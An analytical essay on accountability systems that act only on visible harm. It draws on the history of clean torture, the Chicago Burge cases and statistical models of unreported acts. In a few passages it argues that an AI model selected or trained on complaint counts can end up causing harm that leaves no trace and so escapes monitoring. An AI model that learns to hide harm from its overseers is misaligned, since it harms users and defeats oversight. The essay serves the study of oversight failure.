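# Accountability that depends on visible harm, from torture monitoring to AI oversight

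## What does it mean for accountability to depend on visible harm?

Accountability means that whoever causes a harm has to explain it, repair it or take a punishment for it. Most systems of accountability start from damage that somebody can point to. An official has to open a file only after a doctor notes a bruise, a customer complains or a newspaper reports a crash. This approach takes few resources and often works well enough. Research on torture exposed a weakness in it. The political scientist Darius Rejali (2004) argued in *Civic power and violence* that interrogators who know outsiders are watching turn to methods that leave few marks. Governments are now writing rules for reporting harm from artificial intelligence (AI), and some of those rules also apply only after damage appears.

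The Chicago case of Aaron Patterson shows this weakness. Police arrested Patterson in April 1986 and questioned him about the murder of an elderly couple. According to the Illinois Supreme Court's opinion in *The People of the State of Illinois v. Aaron Patterson* (2000), he testified that officers beat him, suffocated him and threatened him with a gun to make him confess, and that a lieutenant, Jon Burge, asked him "who are they going to believe you or us". Patterson had no injury to show. A judge admitted the confession, a jury convicted him, and he went to death row.

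Andrew Wilson had accused Burge of much the same treatment four years earlier, but Wilson had medical records and photographs of his injuries. According to Northwestern Law's *Aaron Patterson*, the Illinois Supreme Court ordered a new trial for Wilson in 1987. The same court ruled against Patterson in 1992. Patterson had no evidence comparable to Wilson's photographs, though the cases also differed in other ways. Patterson's lawyer, for example, promised the jury evidence that police had forced the confession and then presented none. Patterson left prison in 2003, more than sixteen years after his arrest, when the governor pardoned him as innocent.

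What happens to a system of accountability when harm no longer leaves visible damage? Could the systems that oversee AI fail in the same way?

### From act to consequence

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe six filters between a harm and a public database of AI incidents, meaning events in which an AI system led to harm. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, record it and report it. Then the people who run the database have to pick up the report and judge it to be within scope. Courts, police inspectorates and regulators work through a similar sequence, which in general form runs as follows:

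1. **Act.** A person, an organisation or an AI system does something harmful.
2. **Trace.** The act leaves something that others can observe afterwards, such as an injury, a log entry or a complaint.
3. **Detection.** Somebody notices the trace.
4. **Attribution.** Somebody connects the trace to the party that caused it.
5. **Report.** The finding reaches a body with the power to respond.
6. **Consequence.** That body investigates, orders a repair or punishes.

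The success rates of these steps multiply. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the four steps after the trace succeeds nine times in ten. If every act leaves a trace, about 66 acts in 100 end in a consequence. If only one act in ten leaves a trace, fewer than 7 in 100 do. Better detectives, braver witnesses and stricter judges could raise that figure to at most 10, because the other 90 acts leave no trace.

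Rules add another hurdle, a trigger that must be met before anyone has a duty to report, investigate or punish. In European human rights law, an injury is one such trigger. In *Tomasi v. France* (1992), the European Court of Human Rights held that when a person enters police custody in good health and comes out injured, the state must give a plausible explanation. According to the court's guide on the ban on torture, the burden of proof moves to the authorities because only they know what happened in the cell. The rule is a good one, but the presumption depends on an injury. A detainee without one has to prove the claim beyond reasonable doubt, although the court accepts that strong and consistent inferences can be enough.

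One example is the case of Martxelo Otamendi, the director of a Basque newspaper, whom police in Spain held for five days in 2003 without outside contact. He later described sleep deprivation, forced standing, suffocation and a mock execution. A forensic doctor visited four times, and each time Otamendi declined an examination, saying that he had no marks. The investigating judge closed his complaint based on the doctor's reports and testimony, without hearing the officers or a former cellmate. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that Otamendi's detailed account was credible and that this alone obliged Spain to investigate properly (*The Spanish authorities should have carried out a genuine investigation into allegations*, 2012). The court ruled only on the investigation and did not find that the ill-treatment had happened. Liberties, a civil-liberties organisation, counts five rulings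 against Spain for failing to investigate properly.

A complaint is also a trace, and so was the message that Patterson scratched into a bench in the interrogation room with a paper clip, saying that police had suffocated him. The trial judge excluded photographs of it as hearsay. As late as 2000, prosecutors argued that a man without physical injuries could not introduce evidence about other people whom Burge's officers had allegedly abused. The Illinois Supreme Court rejected that argument and treated injury as one factor among many. For fourteen years, then, the courts gave these traces no weight, which left Patterson in much the same position as if he had left none.

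### Why a trace goes missing

Some harm is spread too thinly to show in any one case. Mengesha and colleagues describe a credit-scoring model that penalises people in certain postcodes. No single applicant has the means to pursue it, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces the system without anyone having identified the pattern. Suppose a fair model would refuse 1,000 of 10,000 applicants, and the biased one refuses those 1,000 and 200 more. The additional 200 people should have been given loans, but none of the 1,200 can tell from their own refusal whether they are among them.

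In other cases the harm is obvious to the people who suffered it, but nobody kept a record. When Patterson's lawyer tried to have the confession thrown out in 1987, the police department's complaints office had no reports suggesting that several other people had been tortured at the same station. Another lawyer pieced together most of the pattern two years later, and only because an anonymous informant inside the department helped. Patterson's lawyers eventually listed 60 other cases.

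Traces can also disappear through selection. An optimizer is any process that keeps what scores well and drops what scores badly. If leaving a trace lowers the score, the process will tend to drop harmful acts that leave traces and keep those that don't. Sometimes the people involved understand this. A review of Rejali's book in Australian Book Review quotes a Cambodian policeman telling his victim in 2000, "This won't leave marks; no one will believe you."

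Selection does not need that kind of understanding, as a weed in rice fields shows. Rice farmers around the Yangtze weeded by hand and pulled up what did not look like rice. Barnyard grass seedlings that happened to grow upright, as young rice does, survived and set seed. Genetic research described in *Hiding in plain sight* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2019) dates the spread of this rice mimic to about 1,000 years ago and concludes that the farmers "unwittingly" helped it along. *Population Genomic Approaches for Weed Science* describes a similar case, false flax, which came to match cultivated flax in appearance, ripening time and seed size. The rice farmers wanted to remove the grass but made it harder to spot. This required only that the grass varied, that weeding removed the plants that did not look like rice, and that the survivors passed on their shape.

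The same conditions can hold at a company. Suppose it judges its chatbot by counting complaints, and each month keeps the version that drew the fewest. A version will do well on that measure if it has stopped giving harmful advice, but also if users don't recognise its harmful advice as harmful. The company could keep the second kind of version without anyone there wanting that outcome. Training an AI model is an optimizer in the same sense, because it strengthens behaviour that scores well.

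The remedy depends on which of these explanations applies. Statistics can reveal a harm that is spread thin, and a duty to keep records can provide evidence where the file is empty. Looking harder helps in both cases. But where selection is at work, looking harder for the same trace can backfire, as when a farmer who gets better at spotting weeds leaves only those that most resemble the crop.

### Deterrence and displacement

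When a monitored party (the person, organisation or AI system whose conduct someone is checking) leaves fewer traces of harm, it may be doing less harm (deterrence) or doing harm in ways that are harder to detect (displacement). Often both happen at once. Scholars Strategy Network's *Why Democracy Does Not Always Improve Human Rights* reports that countries with effective courts commit fewer repressive violations, but that these courts also push officials to hide torture rather than stop it completely.

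An example with hypothetical numbers shows how badly a count can mislead when the two are mixed. Interrogators commit 100 acts of torture a year, all of which leave visible marks, and monitors detect 20% of them. Monitoring then improves, and the detection rate for visible acts rises to 60%. In response, the interrogators stop 10 acts, continue 20 as before, and switch the other 70 to clean torture, meaning methods that leave few or no lasting marks. Monitors detect only 5% of clean torture.

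| | Acts | Share detected | Acts on record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before, visible | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| After, visible | 20 | 60% | 12 |
| After, clean | 70 | 5% | 3.5 |
| After, total | 90 | about 17% | 15.5 |

Records fall from 20 to 15.5, a drop of 22.5%, while harm falls from 100 acts to 90, a drop of 10%. Anyone who judges the new monitoring by the records will think it reduced harm by more than twice as much as it did. Someone who knows that monitors now catch 60% of visible acts, but wrongly assumes that all acts are still visible, will overestimate the improvement even more. They will divide 15.5 by 0.6 and conclude that about 26 acts remain, a drop of 74%.

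Even an observer who knew both detection rates exactly could not work out from the records how many acts took place. If V is the number of visible acts and C the number of clean ones, the number of records is 0.6V + 0.05C, and one equation cannot determine two unknowns. A total of 15.5 records is consistent with about 26 visible acts and no clean ones, with 310 clean acts and no visible ones, and with a long range of mixtures. The number of records could also have risen while harm fell by the same 10%. If 40 of the remaining 90 acts had stayed visible, there would have been 26.5 records.

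So nobody can tell from a falling count alone whether deterrence or displacement caused the fall. The mix of recorded cases gives only a weak hint. In the example, clean acts rise from none of the records to 23% of them, though by then they make up 78% of all acts.

Comparing trends instead of totals does not solve this problem. Mengesha and colleagues favour trends because a stable bias cancels out between two periods, but displacement changes the bias. In the example, the undercount, or the share of acts that go unrecorded, grows from 80% to 83% overall and jumps to 95% for clean acts. They acknowledge a related limit, which is that their method struggles with deliberate harm because attackers declare nothing and failed attacks go unreported.

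### How far the comparison with AI reaches

Interrogators and AI systems can face the same incentive. When penalties depend on the traces an act leaves rather than on the act itself, anything that adjusts to penalties, whether a detective, a company or a model in training, is under pressure to leave fewer traces. The history of torture is a reason to look for displacement in AI oversight, but only evidence about AI systems and the companies that build them can show whether it is happening there, and how much.

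One difference between torture and the AI case is motive. In a talk at the Carnegie Council, *Torture and Democracy* (2008), Rejali described torturers as ordinary people whom organisations choose for their loyalty, and who learn techniques from one another as apprentices learn a craft. They know that they are hurting someone. If Patterson remembered Burge's question correctly, Burge also knew exactly how the lack of a witness protected him. Selecting AI systems by score can produce behaviour that leaves no trace even when the system has no such knowledge, so finding that behaviour would not by itself be evidence of a wish to hide.

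The victims and the severity also differ. Rejali studies only torture in which a state official inflicts pain on a helpless detainee for a state purpose. A refused loan has little in common with that. Some alleged AI harms are very grave, including the suicides over which families have sued chatbot companies, but the people affected are usually scattered users who never meet, and no guard stops them from contacting a lawyer.

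Overseers of AI have one advantage over torture monitors, who cannot rerun an interrogation to see what happened in the room. A developer who has kept a copy of a model can give it the same input a thousand times and watch what it does.

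## What did torturers change when outsiders began to look for marks?

Torturers turned to methods that leave no lasting marks, according to Darius Rejali's *Torture and Democracy* (2007). Rejali calls these methods clean torture, in contrast to scarring torture. Clean torture is old, but it was rare for most of its history. Rejali argues that it became common in the twentieth century because more outsiders were watching for injuries.

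### The monitoring thesis

Leaving marks carries little risk for interrogators when nobody is looking. It may even be useful, since a dictatorship that rules by fear may want people to see the blood, as Darius Rejali points out. But when reporters and judges are looking, an injury is the best evidence a prisoner can have. A prisoner without one is "simply not credible", Rejali said in an interview with Harper's, *Six Questions for Darius Rejali, Author of Torture and Democracy* (2008). Interrogators who have learned this and want a confession without a scandal can give up torture altogether, or give up only the methods that leave marks.

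According to Rejali, torturers' choice of method depends on who is monitoring them, how specialised the monitors are, and how often and how thoroughly they look. Monitors may be local or foreign, and may work inside or outside the prison system. A journalist and a doctor looking at the same prisoner will notice different things, and many injuries heal between infrequent visits. The move to clean torture may therefore happen in stages, since a method that looks clean to a reporter may not look clean to a physician. In his Carnegie Council talk, Rejali said that doctors had become far more important as torture became cleaner, and that torturers had killed some of the doctors who did this work. He took the killings as a sign that the doctors were finding evidence.

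Rejali attributes the shift to clean torture methods to monitoring, and only indirectly to democracy. He argues that democracies adopted these methods first because they had a free press and active civic groups. Authoritarian governments followed once international human rights organisations began to watch them and their foreign aid began to depend on their reputations. His argument concerns the form of torture rather than its amount, and in an essay for the Chronicle of Higher Education, *Why have modern democracies been such important innovators of torture?*, he wrote that authoritarian states have the worse record.

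Rejali still thinks monitoring can work. He told Harper's that the United States stopped most of its police torture in the 1940s and 1950s, when leaders set clear rules, punished even slight violations, protected whistleblowers and required regular medical inspections. A government imposes these measures on its own staff. If it is unwilling, outside organisations have to do the monitoring. Sometimes the torture then stops, but sometimes torturers switch to methods that leave no marks. Rejali adds that in the former Communist bloc the monitoring collapsed, and torturers went back to methods that leave scars.

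### Where and when clean torture appeared

No archive lists the methods that each police force used in each year. Many of the Gestapo's papers, for example, did not survive the war. Rejali therefore read survivors' accounts and charted each technique by year and place. Michael McGregor, reviewing the book in The Oregonian, put its sources at about 2,000, in 14 languages. The chart shows that one scarring device appeared only between northern France and Norway, and only from 1942 to 1944. By 2008, nobody had recorded its use for more than 40 years.

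The table gives some of the dates for clean methods, taken from the talk and from *Expert Report of Darius Rejali, Ph.D*, which Rejali wrote for a lawsuit by men whom American forces had held in Iraq.

| Category | Britain, France and the United States | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | Army punishment from the 1880s; American police by the 1920s; British Palestine, 1937–1939 | Soviet secret police, 1930s; German concentration camps; Latin America |
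| Restraint | British India, 1910–1930; American military prisons, First World War; French Algeria, 1957–1959; Northern Ireland, 1971 | German concentration camps; North Vietnam, 1960s; Brazil and the Philippines, 1970s; Iran and El Salvador, 1980s |
| Electrical | French Vietnam, 1931 | Gestapo in France, 1940s; about nine countries in total before 1960, then twice as many each decade |

In an early case from the positional row, West European armies in the 1880s replaced the whipping of soldiers with a positional punishment that left fewer visible marks. Soldiers hated it, and the armies eventually banned it too. By the 1920s it was routine in American police stations, and in 1931 a national commission found many departments using it to force confessions.

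Rejali found that practitioners taught one another the techniques, often after a war, and found no policy behind the spread. American soldiers learned a form of water torture in the Philippines around 1902, and it appeared across the American South when veterans became policemen. A French colonial official who served in the Vichy police passed electrical torture to the Gestapo. In a review of Rejali's book, Tabak (2008) notes that Gestapo agents outside France typically used neither electrical nor water torture.

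### Efficiency, ideology and culture

Rejali considers three explanations for the change other than monitoring. One is scientific efficiency, the idea that interrogators adopted modern methods because they worked better. His counterexample is electrical torture. It can kill prisoners or leave them temporarily unable to speak, a serious drawback if the aim is to get information, yet it spread faster than almost any other method he describes.

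This is a good reply to the claim that clean torture is better at producing information, but a weaker one if the aim is a confession. A confession is useful to the police only if a court accepts it, and a court is more likely to accept one from a defendant with no bruises. Clean methods are efficient in that sense, but only because a judge is looking for marks, so monitoring still explains their use.

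Ideology does not explain the dates well. American police, Stalin's secret police and British forces in Palestine all used positional torture between the two world wars, though they had no obvious ideology in common. Tabak's observation also shows that the Gestapo used different methods in different countries, even though its ideology was the same.

Rejali gives culture some role. He describes a French style, which combines electricity and water, and an Anglo-American style, which uses positional torture, exhaustion and sleep deprivation. Training and habit can explain why a particular police force uses one style rather than the other, but they can't easily explain why forces with different habits all moved away from scarring in the same few decades.

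### Objections

Many people avoided leaving marks for reasons unrelated to human rights monitors. Rejali himself describes slave dealers who used clean methods because scars lowered a slave's price, ship captains who avoided maiming sailors they could not replace at sea, and Stalin's police, who needed confessions to look voluntary at show trials. He replies that these were niche practices and that the question is how they became ordinary. He seems right about the timing, but the concentration camps don't fit his explanation well. The Gestapo routinely used positional torture there, and Tabak writes that the Nazis were apparently not worried about international monitors. A clean method alone is therefore weak evidence that the person using it feared exposure.

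Tabak admired the book but found it odd that Rejali offers no statistical analysis to support his claims. Rejali's figures for electrical torture start at nine countries before 1960 and double every decade, which would mean 18 by 1970, 36 by 1980 and 72 by 1990. He reads this growth as a response to monitoring. But imitation would also produce steady doubling if each country that used the method taught it to one more every ten years, and Rejali's own history has many examples of people teaching one another. Separating the two explanations would require knowing whether countries under closer watch adopted the method sooner. Political scientists have since run statistical tests of parts of the thesis.

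The records are also harder to interpret because the meaning of "torture" has changed. *What We Talk About When We Talk About Torture*, a review essay in the journal Humanity, traces how it changed during the 1970s. When British troops used several clean methods on detainees in Northern Ireland in 1971, the newspaper story that first reported it in mainland Britain called it "brutality". Even Amnesty International did not routinely call it torture. Within a few years, Amnesty's campaign had made torture a category of its own, and medical groups had formed to document it.

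According to the essay, Rejali is persuasive, but this history makes his dates less certain. He thinks Amnesty and similar organisations pushed torturers towards clean methods. The same organisations collected testimony about clean methods that earlier observers might have ignored, so some of the rise after 1970 could be due to more recording. Gilmore (2008), in *Review of Darius Rejali's Torture and Democracy*, judged that recent human rights reports confirmed Rejali's hypothesis, but such reports would show more clean torture whether torturers were using it more or observers were only recording it more.

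Rejali counts any practice that fits his own definition, whatever people called it at the time. This accounts for changes in terminology, but it doesn't help with cases that nobody recorded.

His best evidence against both imitation and better recording is the return to scarring where monitoring collapsed, since neither explanation gives a reason to expect a reversal. In the talk, though, he gave it a single sentence and named no country. The decline of scarring methods is also evidence against better recording, which should have turned up more cases of every kind. On balance, the mapping is good evidence that clean methods spread widely and that democracies used many of them early, but weaker evidence that monitoring was the main reason.

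### The Chicago police cases

Rejali said in his talk that two-thirds of torture cases in democracies have nothing to do with a national emergency. Often the police are under pressure to keep the streets orderly, and nobody asks how they do it. His example was Jon Burge, the Chicago police commander whom Aaron Patterson and Andrew Wilson accused of torture. *Chicago Police Torture and the Limits of Human Rights Enforcement* (2024), by the political scientist Mark Berlin, is the fullest analysis of why nobody stopped Burge for so long.

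Between 1972 and 1991, Berlin writes, Burge and a network of detectives tortured more than 100 criminal suspects, almost all of them Black men, usually to make them confess to murder or another serious crime. Courts sentenced at least twelve of them to death. The detectives beat some suspects but also often used clean methods, including suffocation.

American law bars confessions that police obtain by torture. A defendant who says this happened can file a motion to suppress, which asks the judge to exclude the confession before trial. Many of the Chicago suspects did so. Until Wilson's civil trial in 1989, every Cook County judge who heard such a claim rejected it. Official bodies later found many of these claims credible.

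Usually only the suspect and the detectives had been in the room, so the judge at a hearing had to choose between the word of a man charged with a serious crime and the word of several officers. An injury could have persuaded the judge to believe the suspect, but clean methods often left none to show. Race also counted against the defendants, in a court system with a long record of bias against Black people.

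Judges had their own reasons to side with the police. They had to win elections, and excluding a murder suspect's confession could make them look soft on crime. In a 1988 survey, 8 of 11 felony trial judges agreed that judges would suppress evidence more often if they were insulated from public pressure. Many judges also had past ties to prosecutors or the police. Of the 61 judges in the county's felony courts in 2002, 67% were former prosecutors, and 18 had been materially involved in torture cases as prosecutors or detectives. Judge John Mannion, a former detective, had worked alongside a man whom the defendant Stanley Howard accused of torturing him. Mannion still heard Howard's motion in 1987 and denied it. Howard went to death row and later received a pardon and a settlement of nearly $2 million.

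Chicago shows clearly how missing marks can protect torturers, but it is much weaker evidence that scrutiny caused the detectives to choose clean methods. Showing that would require a shift from scarring methods to clean ones as judges or reporters paid more attention, and Berlin describes no such shift. Burge, a Vietnam veteran, is thought to have begun torturing suspects in 1972, soon after he became a detective. Rejali said in his talk that the methods in the allegations against Burge's detectives were well known in the Mekong Delta in the 1960s. The detectives may have used clean methods because those were the ones they had learned.

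### What was different about Andrew Wilson

Police arrested Wilson in 1982 for the murder of two officers. His interrogation left him with burns and other injuries, and the medical director of the county jail wrote to the police superintendent about them. Unusually, the superintendent opened a complaint himself, which went to the Office of Professional Standards, the civilian unit that investigated police misconduct. The office left the complaint open for three years without investigating it, then closed it as "not sustained", meaning there was too little evidence to decide.

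Wilson had injuries, medical records and photographs, and he still lost before the trial judge and the complaints office. His evidence first succeeded in the Illinois Supreme Court in 1987. His injuries made it possible for him to win but did not guarantee it. The crime also mattered, because the murder of two policemen kept the case in the newspapers and led to years of litigation. Wilson eventually sued Burge in federal court.

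During that trial, in 1989, Wilson's lawyers began to receive anonymous letters, apparently from someone inside Burge's station. The letters named another man whom Burge had tortured, Melvin Jones, and described a cover-up. Jones led the lawyers to several more victims. The judge refused to let most of them testify, and Wilson lost the case, but by then people outside the courtroom knew there were other victims.

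### Why a pattern could do what single cases could not

Berlin describes the judges' problem in Bayesian terms, as a question of how far new evidence should shift a prior belief. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a judge starts with a 2% belief that a certain group of detectives tortures suspects, and that a detailed accusation is three times as likely if they do as if they don't. One accusation raises the judge's belief to about 6%, so the judge still sides with the detectives. Five accusations raise it to 83%, and ten to 99.9%, provided that the accusers did not copy one another.

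Cook County's judges mostly heard the accusations one at a time. With these numbers, a hundred judges could each hear one accusation, arrive at 6% and deny the motion without misreading the evidence in the file. The denials then made the next claim harder to believe. Berlin points out that when judges keep dismissing such claims, journalists have little reason to suspect a pattern. In the 17 years before Wilson's civil trial ended, Chicago's two main newspapers mentioned torture allegations against these detectives in only two cases.

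After the letters, other people began to connect the cases. Citizens Alert, a local group campaigning for police accountability, brought 35 organisations into a coalition against police torture. The journalist John Conroy, who had attended almost every day of the two civil trials, published a 20,000-word article in January 1990. Starting from the article, two investigators at the Office of Professional Standards re-examined Wilson's complaint and the wider allegations. In October 1990 they concluded that Burge had tortured Wilson and that torture at the station was "systematic", with 50 potential victims over 13 years. The city fired Burge in 1993.

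The change soon affected criminal cases. In September 1991, detectives arrested Marcus Wiggins, who was 13, on suspicion of a gang murder, and he signed a confession after they allegedly beat him and gave him electric shocks. His lawyer obtained the two investigators' reports, which were still under seal, and cited them in a motion to suppress the confession. The judge granted the motion, and prosecutors dropped the case. The reports may not have been the only reason, since Wiggins was a child and activists were now watching the courts. Over the following decades, a string of other survivors used the pattern of abuse to overturn their convictions.

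A pattern shows that certain detectives tortured people and makes a new accusation against them more believable, but it can't establish that they tortured a particular suspect. It also takes years to assemble. In 2006, special prosecutors concluded that there was enough evidence to charge Burge with torturing three men, but the legal deadline had passed. Federal prosecutors charged him with perjury and obstruction of justice instead.

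### Berlin's rival explanation

Berlin accepts that missing marks made the suspects harder to believe, but he doesn't think disbelief explains nearly twenty years of failure. He attributes the failure to the victims' low social standing. He distinguishes repression, which is state violence for political ends, from oppression, which has other motives, such as individual officers' prejudice or the rewards for closing a case. Victims of oppression tend to be poor and marginal. They seldom have organisations to take up their cause, the public has little sympathy for them, and nobody collects their accounts in one place.

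There is good evidence that the public had little sympathy for victims of police brutality. After Wilson's arrest, the columnist Mike Royko, a well-known critic of the city's political machine, wrote that there was "no reason to complain" about heavy-handed officers. In 1983 a television investigation of 13,000 brutality complaints found that the Office of Professional Standards had upheld only 6%. Researchers who surveyed the public before and after the broadcasts found that viewers came to see police brutality as more important, but still ranked it below every other urban problem in the survey.

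Berlin also argues that the difficulty of being believed can't have been decisive, because survivors later won in the same courts. This is less convincing. The change after 1989 was largely in the evidence, since reports about other victims could now partly take the place of an injury as evidence. That is roughly what one would expect if the lack of a trace had been the obstacle.

Berlin compares Burge's victims with the Black Panthers, a radical political party. In December 1969, Chicago police raided a house and killed two members, including the local chairman, Fred Hampton. The party had lawyers, allies and a public profile. Within eight days a newspaper had challenged the official account. By the following May the state's attorney, who went on to lose his next election, had dropped the charges against the survivors. But the raid left two bodies and a house full of bullet holes, and a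 federal grand jury concluded that police had fired all but one of nearly 100 rounds. The Panthers had both better connections and better physical evidence than Burge's victims, so the comparison can't show which advantage explains the different outcome. Berlin calls the comparison imperfect because the types of abuse differed.

A well-connected victim with no marks would be a cleaner test. Chicago doesn't offer one, but Martxelo Otamendi, the Basque newspaper director, comes close. He had a public position and a detailed story, and the Spanish judge still closed his complaint. Wilson, by contrast, had plenty of marks but hardly any sympathy. The complaints office first closed his case without upholding it, and found in his favour only in 1990, after other victims had come to light. Two cases from different legal systems can't settle much, but they suggest that a lack of marks or a lack of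 sympathy can alone block a claim for years. Most of the Chicago suspects had both disadvantages, which reinforced each other. Without marks, they needed to show a pattern of abuse, but so few people cared about them that nobody assembled one until an insider wrote to Wilson's lawyers.

Chicago's own figures did not reveal the torture by Burge's detectives. Harold Washington, who became the city's first Black mayor in 1983, had promised to replace the Office of Professional Standards with an independent agency, but he dropped the idea before the election and later appointed a reformer, David Fogel, to run the existing office. While Washington was mayor, brutality complaints and police shootings fell, and commentators gave his reforms some of the credit. Citizens Alert stopped asking for a new agency. After his re-election in 1987, Washington reportedly told Fogel that, thanks to Fogel's work,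 the police were no longer a problem for him. Berlin writes that the torture became more frequent in those same years. The fall in complaints may well have reflected less violence by officers on patrol. The office also received complaints about the torture but did not uphold them at the time.

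## Did scrutiny reduce torture or only hide it?

Scrutiny has probably both reduced torture and hidden it, but nobody has measured well how much of each it has done. As the Chicago complaints showed, we can't tell which happened from a falling count alone. Researchers can learn more by counting clean and scarring torture separately, or by using sources other than complaints. Of the three teams that have tried, one used Amnesty International's allegations, another scored 16 countries over thirty years, and the third used interviews with tens of thousands of Mexican prisoners.

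### Elections, courts and the choice of method

Conrad, Hill and Moore (2018), in *Torture and the limits of democratic institutions*, argue that leaders' need to hide torture depends on whom they answer to. Governments mostly torture people whom voters find threatening, such as criminal suspects, so leaders who answer only to voters lose little when a victim shows his scars. Powerful courts also protect unpopular minorities, so leaders who face them want to be able to deny torture. They therefore predicted more scarring torture in countries with contested elections, and more clean torture, which leaves no scars, in countries with powerful courts.

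They tested this on Amnesty's allegations from 1995 to 2005, which a research project had sorted by method. The standard of proof behind these allegations is lower than a criminal court's. Amnesty International (2021) describes acting on "credible evidence of torture" even when nobody can identify the torturer. A low standard is useful because victims of clean torture can seldom meet a high one. But each entry is still only an allegation that Amnesty believed, and a year without entries may only mean that Amnesty heard of no torture.

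Missing information is easily mistaken for good news. *Democratic Elections Deter Torture, Right?* (Moore 2013) included a world map of torture allegations, in which green was meant to mark countries that Amnesty had not accused. India was green, and a reader asked whether there had really been no allegations against it. Amnesty had accused India but had not specified how widespread the torture was, and the mapmakers had coloured such countries green by mistake.

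The 2018 estimates supported both predictions. Five years earlier, Moore had described preliminary results showing more clean torture and less scarring torture where courts were independent. Displacement should produce this pattern, with one form rising where the other falls. But Conrad and colleagues report in the 2018 article's abstract only that clean torture rises under powerful courts, and make no claim about scarring torture under those courts. A rise in clean torture alone is weaker evidence of displacement, since it could also reflect more torture overall or better reporting.

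The result for elections surprised Moore, who had expected them to make no difference. He and Conrad added almost every control variable that colleagues suggested, but the link with scarring torture remained. Moore was also unhappy with the statistical model they were using at the time. One possible explanation for the result is that voters would tolerate visible torture. In a survey of Americans in November 2012, 23% of the respondents who saw a list of judges, police officers, soldiers and immigration officials thought that at least one of these groups should have the authority to whip a detainee during interrogation. A commenter objected that opinion in one country can't test a pattern across many countries. That seems right, though the survey does make the explanation more plausible.

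### Estimating the acts that nobody reported

A plain count of allegations mixes up how much torture there was with how much Amnesty managed to learn about it. Conrad and colleagues therefore used an undercount model, which starts from a simple relationship:

*expected reports = true acts × chance that an act leads to a report*

One set of variables predicts the true number of acts and another predicts the chance that an act is reported. Both can differ between countries and years. The researchers look for the pair of predictions that together best fit the reports. Their version is called an undercount negative binomial, after a probability distribution for counts that vary more than independent random events would. They cite Jonathan Feinstein's 1989 study of safety violations at American nuclear power plants, where inspectors may also find only some of the violations.

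Suppose two countries each have 30 reports of torture in a year. In the first, each act has a 0.3 chance of leading to a report, so the best estimate is 30 ÷ 0.3 = 100 acts. In the second, the chance is 0.6, so the best estimate is 50 acts. A ranking by reports would put the two countries level, although the estimated number of acts is twice as high in the first.

The chances of 0.3 and 0.6 are hard to estimate, since 30 reports could also come from 300 acts that each had a 0.1 chance of being reported. The most convincing way to separate the number of acts from the chance of a report is to find something that changes that chance but doesn't affect torture. Access for Amnesty's researchers might work. Suppose, hypothetically, that a country lets them in and Amnesty's reports rise from 30 to 60 while police practice stays the same. Access has then doubled the chance of a report. But the estimate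 will be wrong if access also deters torture, or if Amnesty sends people wherever torture is getting worse.

Even a clean example of this kind reveals only the ratio between the two reporting rates. A rise from 30 to 60 reports fits 100 acts with reporting rates of 0.3 and 0.6 as well as it fits 300 acts with rates of 0.1 and 0.2. To choose between these explanations, researchers must assume the shape of the curve that links access to reporting. Comparisons between countries may therefore be more reliable than estimates of the number of acts in any one country.

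The basic model also does not account for false or duplicate allegations. If 10 of the first country's 30 reports were false, the estimate should be about 67 acts instead of 100.

Powerful courts may make clean torture easier to report, because they give lawyers a reason to take statements and victims a reason to come forward. This is the most worrying possibility for the question of displacement. If two countries each had 100 acts of clean torture, and the chance of a report were 0.1 in the one with weak courts and 0.2 in the one with powerful courts, Amnesty would record 10 acts in the first and 20 in the second. A researcher who assumed equal reporting chances would conclude that powerful courts are associated with twice as much clean torture. The undercount model can correct for this only if it includes the effect of courts on reporting and separates it from their effect on torture.

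The preliminary results suggest that increased reporting is not the whole explanation. If courts had only brought more torture to light, allegations of scarring torture should have risen too, but Moore reports that they fell. Courts might still help most with claims of clean torture, since victims with scars need less help to be believed.

A link between strong courts and clean torture also doesn't show that police switched methods. Police in countries with strong courts may have learned clean techniques from their predecessors, as Rejali's history of national styles suggests. Testing whether they switched would require following the same police forces as their courts grew stronger.

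None of this makes courts useless, since countries with effective courts commit fewer violations overall, as Scholars Strategy Network reports.

### Sixteen countries over thirty years

In their book *Does Torture Prevention Work?* (2016), Richard Carver and Lisa Handley scored the incidence of torture and 66 preventive measures in 16 countries from 1985 to 2014, and looked at which measures went with less torture. According to the Association for the Prevention of Torture's *Does torture prevention work?*, torture decreased in all 16 countries. The association campaigns for prevention and commissioned the study, so it had an interest in a favorable result.

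Carver and Handley grouped the measures and calculated how closely each group correlated with the torture score. A correlation of −1 would mean that torture fell along a straight line as practice improved, and 0 would mean no straight-line relationship. The last column shows the square of the correlation, which is the share of the variation in torture that each group could account for on its own.

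| Practice | Correlation with torture | Share of variation |
|---|---|---|
| Detention | −0.763 | 58% |
| Prosecution | −0.558 | 31% |
| Monitoring | −0.457 | 21% |
| Complaints | −0.312 | 10% |

Good detention practice includes letting detainees see a lawyer and telling their families about the arrest as soon as custody begins. These steps do not depend on anyone finding an injury. Complaints bodies, which had the weakest link with torture, usually have to wait for a victim to come forward, and a victim without marks may not be believed. The table's order is therefore what we would expect if systems that rely on visible harm work less well.

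Other explanations fit the same order, though. A police force that lets lawyers in may already have decided to stop torturing, in which case letting them in is partly a sign of the change rather than its cause. Political will could also both improve detention practice and reduce torture.

Carver and Handley also ran a regression, which estimates what each group of measures adds when the others stay the same. Only detention practice remained statistically significant. Monitoring may still have reduced torture indirectly, by improving detention practice. As the Association for the Prevention of Torture points out, Carver and Handley stress that many improvements in detention began with recommendations from monitoring bodies. If monitors persuade a government to let lawyers into police stations, and the lawyers then prevent torture, some of the credit belongs to the monitors. The regression's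 estimate for monitoring leaves out this contribution because it compares countries with equally good detention practice.

The study also offers little evidence about the independent bodies that the Optional Protocol to the UN Convention against Torture requires states to set up to visit places of detention. Only two of the 16 countries had such a body in operation, and only for part of the period.

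Displacement might explain the fall in the scores. If police moved from beating people to suffocating them, and outsiders heard about fewer cases as a result, the scores could fall even if torture did not. Carver and Handley distinguished torture by severity, but not by how easy each method is to detect. Severity is a poor substitute for detectability because suffocation is severe and may leave no mark.

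Concealment is unlikely to be the full explanation. Human rights organisations became better at documenting clean torture over these decades, which should have pushed the scores up. The measure with the strongest link to torture should also block both clean torture and torture that leaves marks, since an interrogator can't easily suffocate a suspect in front of a lawyer. But this is an argument about what lawyers should prevent, and the scores can't confirm it.

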